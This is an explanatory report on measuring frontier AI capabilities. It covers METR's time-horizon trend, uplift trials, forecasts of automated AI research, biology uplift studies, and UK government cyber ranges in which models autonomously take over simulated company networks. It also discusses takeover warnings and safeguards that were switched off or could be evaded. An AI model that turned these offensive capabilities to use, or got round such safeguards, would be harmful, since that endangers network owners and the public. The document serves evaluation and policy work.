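The human baseline comes from contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They got the same instructions and tools as the models. METR paid them extra for speed or success, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. An attempt failed if the contractor gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person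 than an ordinary average would.

The people METR timed were new to the code. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and thinks their times probably overstate how long a professional would need for similar work in a familiar job. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including them would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The only bias ErnestScribbler could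 not test for was that METR might have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to the others, and progress would look slower than it was.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 models, finds that how long a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI over only part of the range. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart, which has a logarithmic scale, need not mean that ability grew at a steady rate.

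### From two seconds to a working week

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Within two months METR had measured about 12 hours for its successor, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast.

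| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The figures at the bottom are much less certain than those in the middle. For Opus 4.6 the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they would take people. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it addressed this limit with a larger task set,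 which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set.

METR first reported that horizons doubled about every seven months, or roughly 3.3-fold growth a year. The recent figure is 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. If today's horizon is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000, the horizon must double another 5.6 times to reach a working year. That would take 20 months at the recent pace and more than three years at the older one. A 2.3-fold error in today's horizon would move the date by only about four months at the recent pace. A forecaster can therefore tolerate considerable uncertainty about the people in the baseline if the doubling time is right and holds.

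### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's tasks are self-contained, so a long horizon doesn't establish that AI helps programmers on projects they already know. METR tested this in early 2025 with an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without AI help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

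Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

The trial had only sixteen developers, and they knew their code unusually well, which left AI less to contribute. The slowdown also applies only to the models and tools of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of less than an hour, so the trial is weak evidence about working with a model whose horizon is a week. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters for longer, because companies still ask staff how much AI helps them.

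METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results the following February, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because the experiment was likely to miss the tasks on which AI helped most. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks for that reason.

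A pilot in November 2026 avoided this problem by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and tried to shorten the running time of a script that trains a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure comes from one task and compares two models, so it can't be combined with the 19 percent slowdown of 2025, but it suggests that help from AI was still increasing quickly in 2026.

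### When a software task counts as finished

For years the standard coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source Python projects. A model changes the code, and software tests check whether the change solves the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had been trained on some of the problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, both by unknown amounts, so correcting the old scores would require checking the problems one by one.

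Even correct tests don't show whether a change is good enough to use. Maintainers of open-source projects decide what goes into the code, and they may refuse a change that works but is hard to read or update. The coding company Cognition tries to measure this in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This standard is stricter than passing the tests, but the human baseline shouldn't be set at 100 percent, because maintainers also reject many changes written by people.

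A model's score can also depend on the software around it, which manages its memory and passes its actions to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored below 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup.

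OpenAI's model is therefore 21 points ahead or about 9 points behind, depending on which of its scores a reader picks. The standard setup is fairer for ranking the two. The 100 percent result is more informative for a regulator who wants to know whether an ability exists, because anyone who wanted to use the ability would adapt the setup too.

### Work without an automatic check

Tasks with answers that software can check are easier to score and to train on. A company can let a model attempt them millions of times and reward each success. A choice of research direction can't be rewarded this way, or can be only years later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at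 random from the work of AI companies, horizons seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap, using data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's tasks. At 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison uses horizons inferred from a general capability index, not ones that METR measured on those models, which may explain part of his disagreement with Redwood. Both put horizons on ordinary company work below those on the benchmark, but their estimates of the gap differ by a factor of more than ten.

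Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two models that lead Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks.

METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Still, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models were rated "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish, because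 people have to grade every answer and researchers therefore collect far fewer results.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast to draw on coding ability. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at a leading company, speeds up research on its successors and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind it, has published updates since.

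The title is easy to misread as a prediction that this will probably happen in 2027. In November 2025 the writers added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, every other year less, and the years after 2028 more than half in total, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen after 2028.

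In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the scenario's 2027 events would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario was too fast, but by less than many critics expected of a forecast so far from the consensus.

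Forecasts soon moved earlier because of METR's chart. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a constant four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone makes the date about six months earlier. He based the lower requirement on how impressive he found Opus 4.6.

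Nobody knows what the right horizon requirement is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) called this uncertainty a huge weakness of their method and added that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to replacing a company's engineers. People also disagree about whether doublings will get faster as models improve. The group began to use two other measures, company revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers.

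### An estimate from inside Anthropic

The forecasts changed again in November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

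The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. On that index, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

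Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Shorter versions omitted some of these limits within weeks. The one-sentence summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentions the doubling but not its restriction to well-specified tasks. Newsroom America credited AI with the whole acceleration, instead of about 80 percent of it, when it wrote that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

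Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the part of the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. Taking 80 percent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure, 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the true overall pace is 1.3 times the historical pace, and 2.4 if it is 3 times. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their earlier model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

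All of the update's writers now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The table lists the dates their separate methods give for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

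| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing help from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the earlier model that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

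The agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, because several of the methods draw on the same company and the same few months. The staff reports may be mistaken in the same way as the developers' reports in METR's 2025 trial, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such reports may be too optimistic. The February date is open to further doubt because it comes from a model that had assigned a very low probability to the observed speed-up, and the group had not worked out why the model was wrong.

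Still, all five methods give dates within the next two years, and the earlier model predicted too little progress. The dates would be many years later only if METR's figure were near the bottom of its range or the gains were limited to tasks that software can check.

### From the chart to proposals for a pause

Governments had seen the chart before these forecasts appeared. It is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policy readers. After the November assessment, forecasters began to recommend policy themselves. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because, they argued, companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,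 also called for a pause and warned that AI might take over within six to twelve months. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar has made it a priority to ban AI that builds better AI, according to Reason magazine.

These proposals depend on a measurement far more than the White House's 2016 recommendations did. If AI is about to take over the research that produces its successors, a pause in 2029 would come too late. If the speed-up is real but judgement, computing power or experiments soon limit it, an early pause would delay useful medicine and science for less benefit. The range from 1.3 to 3 is consistent with both possibilities.

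Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan drew different conclusions that same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research. But they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they expect AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They therefore prioritise reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

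The main disagreement is about whether AI research can speed up without waiting for the rest of society. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it benefits from a better model, as radiology has shown. An AI company can use its own model internally the day it is ready, and its experiments run on computers, so AI research is one of the fields that slow institutions delay least. But the results from Epoch's staff tasks and METR's judgement tasks support Kapoor and his colleagues on what models still do badly, which includes choosing which experiment to run. Their case would weaken considerably if models began to pass those tests as quickly as they passed coding tests.

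### Older forecasts of general AI

At first, the government did not expect general AI soon. In October 2016 Holdren and Smith wrote that it was "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. The National Science and Technology Council defined general AI as at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. A footnote gave a much wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away.

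The council had reason to be cautious about early dates. In a footnote, it recalls that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The council concluded that superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, arguing that the sensible measures were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for long-term research.

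The 20 years end in 2036, so the forecast could still come true. But if an event is "very unlikely" within 20 years, evidence this strong that it is coming should rarely appear by the halfway point. Models now complete coding tasks that take a week, and forecasters who follow them closely see a substantial chance of expert-level AI before 2028. The advice has held up less well than the date, because a pause is a different policy from a research grant.

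Surveys of AI researchers had given similar dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Their combined answer gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, or by about 2061. They expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots were doing so by about the end of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The date for all tasks had moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before.

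Both surveys define the milestone by human performance, but the forecast date depends heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the 50 percent date was 2047 when the question asked about machines that could do every task, and 2116 when it asked about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do all the tasks should be able to do the occupations as well. Yet the 69-year gap between the answers is five times as large as the revision that made news. An official who quotes 2047 without the question therefore omits information needed to interpret the forecast.

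## Biology and hacking tests that trigger safeguards

Some test results now lead to action more directly than forecasts, which change policy only if they persuade somebody. This is because AI companies have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework or a law requires extra safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or limits on who can use a model.

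In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models. The company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, though it had not established this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials in which novices worked on planning tasks contributed to the decision. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that people with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well in these trials as people without it, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with its ordinary protections.

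### Virologists and models on the same questions

The best-known biology test in these decisions is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in 2025. Experts wrote the questions, which cover laboratory work that has gone wrong and sometimes include images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer scores only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

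The virologists who set the human baseline answered questions they had not seen before, drawn from their own sub-areas. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of them. The table combines these results with scores that Zhang and colleagues later collected from novices. Its last column gives scores on an easier form of the test, with slightly different questions and only one right answer to each.

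| Who answered | Every statement right | One answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | – |
| Virologists, in their own fields | 22.2% | – |
| Novices with the internet and AI | 27.7% | – |
| OpenAI's o1 | 35% | 59% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 44% | 59% |

The experts' score of 22 percent reflects a harsh scoring rule, which gives credit for a question only if every statement in it is judged correctly. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78 percent of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or 23 percent. A model that is right about 87 percent of the statements gets all six right 43 percent of the time. On these assumptions, o3 scored twice as high as the virologists by being about nine points better on individual statements.

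The safety reports for o3, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all included versions of the test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that the results depended heavily on which version was used. OpenAI used the single-answer form, on which o3 and the older o1 tied at 59 percent, so its report showed no progress. The full form later showed a nine-point gain. Google's report gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them from other publications, Gemini was ahead of experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest. However, the virology comparison was skewed in Gemini's favor, because the model took the easier form of the test and the experts took the harder one.

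The 94 percent figure has kept its main qualification better than most of the claims in earlier sections. An essay on AI policy from METR (2026), by one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial, still specifies that o3 beat the experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The bigger problem is that the test compares a model working alone with experts, while Anthropic's decision depended on what a novice could do with the model's help.

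### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues measured how much AI helps novices in an uplift study with 57 novice participants, using eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Participants with AI could use several models at once and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On three of the four tests with expert scores, including the virology test, novices with AI did better than experts without it.

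AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is nearly three and a half times as high. The headline result, that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. The virology scores come from only ten people, all without a scientific background, who alternated between working with and without AI.

AI did not help on one set of long virology tasks, where novices scored 53 percent with it and 58 percent without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably reduced how much AI could help. On most tests, the best model alone scored higher than novices using AI, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

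### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices physically carry out biology experiments, rather than answer questions about them. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

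Participants worked in a laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

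Other measures modestly favoured AI. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

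The low completion rates made the trial much less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, doubling the odds of success would have brought the AI group to about 12 percent, a difference that a trial of this size would detect only 36 percent of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models but poor evidence against a moderate one.

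The trial still changed some expectations. According to METR's essay, several people somewhat lowered their risk estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the results and one another's answers. Respondents also said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would associate it with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

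### Why a high score can go with a small uplift

The results are compatible if success in the laboratory depends on several steps and AI helps with only some of them. In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 40 percent chance of planning an experiment correctly without AI and an 80 percent chance with it. Two manual steps follow, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.6 percent, without AI and 7.2 percent with it. AI doubles the success rate, but in groups of 77 that means about three successes without AI and five or six with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

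How much a model helps also depends on who is asking. Experts write the virology test's questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

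Part of the shortfall came from bad advice, which better models can correct. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records. On one task, the original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials chose the right ones. But many had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

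The success rate at the manual stage may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12/29), although the people who planned correctly may have been better at the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. The researchers expect a repeat of the trial with newer models to find more uplift.

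The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the computer study with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work. That distinction is becoming less clear. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, and instructions that one model wrote for a laboratory robot worked in three validation experiments. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that governments shouldn't rely on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse. This evidence points to more uplift than the 2025 trial found, but no published trial of comparable size has measured uplift with 2026 models.

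### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology because real attacks also happen on computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. It puts a model on one of these networks, gives it a goal and measures how far it gets.

One cyber range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Because this estimate isn't based on the scores of people who took the test, the results don't establish that a model is better than any particular group of hackers.

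In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

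The network was small and weakly defended. No security staff were watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack poorly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos claims

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Critics suspected exaggeration, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good and had caused no disaster.

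Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two abilities that Anthropic had claimed together, finding weaknesses in software and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of those weaknesses). To measure exploit writing, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

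The comparison with GPT-5.5 had confused people for two reasons. Some benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Other benchmarks were nearly saturated, including the 40-task Cybench. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still cited Mythos to policymakers, in testimony on AI security, as the first model to complete every Cybench task.

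Epoch was less sure about finding weaknesses. In April, 21 large organisations reported 142 percent more serious weaknesses than their 2025 level, and in May they reported 262 percent more. But they had also begun spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers.

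Epoch AI concluded that the jump in writing exploits was real, and that the practical gain in finding weaknesses probably came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. This claim is narrower than Anthropic's, but it still justifies giving defenders a head start, because companies have less time to install fixes when attackers can quickly turn a known weakness into an exploit.

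### GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. It suspended internal work on Astra that lacked newly required security controls, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*. By early September the company had confirmed the rating, which it had never given to a model before (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards.

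The UK institute published an outside check in December. It had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency. The range has stronger security controls and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds the number of runs.

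| Model | Range | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A fault in the testing equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 74 percent, based on a 95 percent interval. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Its median run cost $168.

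Three conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The institute ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability, because a criminal might steal the model or get round its filters, but the result therefore doesn't show what the public can do with the released version. The effect of the extra access is harder to assess. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if it had the same extra access, that alone did not make the range easy.

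The institute considers the result supporting evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models. Both models did original security research during the attacks, which is directly relevant to their ability to find unknown flaws. A test on a single simulated network can't show that a model would succeed against "many well-protected systems", especially if defenders are watching them, but OpenAI had based its rating on other evidence months earlier.

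The test was already out of date as a measure of progress when the institute published the results. The institute had expected it to last "for a lot longer", but both Astra models saturated it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The institute had also underestimated the pace of progress in earlier forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports.

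The Zero Energy result led to official advice almost at once. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported the next day that the National Cyber Security Centre had urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice is sensible even if real networks are harder to attack than Zero Energy, because updating software and controlling access are worthwhile anyway.

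### Acting too early and acting too late

A company that relies on these tests may add unnecessary safeguards because a test overstated what a model can do, or leave out needed ones because a test missed a danger. Unnecessary safeguards hinder legitimate work. A filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks those from vaccine researchers, and restricting a hacking model keeps it from the maintainers of small software projects as well as from criminals.

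Tests can miss a danger in several ways. The easier form of the virology test did not show the improvement from o1 to o3. Mythos Preview failed to complete the institute's Cooling Tower range, built around industrial equipment, in April. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result did not show whether it could attack the equipment. The newer version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

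Stopping a test too early can also hide an ability. The institute ended each April attempt after 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, and an attacker with more money could let it continue.

Which mistake is worse depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the danger is real, which has probability *p*. They are worth adding if *pL* is greater than *C*. If the loss would be 100 times the cost, any chance of danger above 1 percent is enough. This reasoning supports adding safeguards when a company can't rule out a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. OpenAI took a similar approach in June 2025, strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and consulting outside experts as its models neared the "High" threshold for biology.

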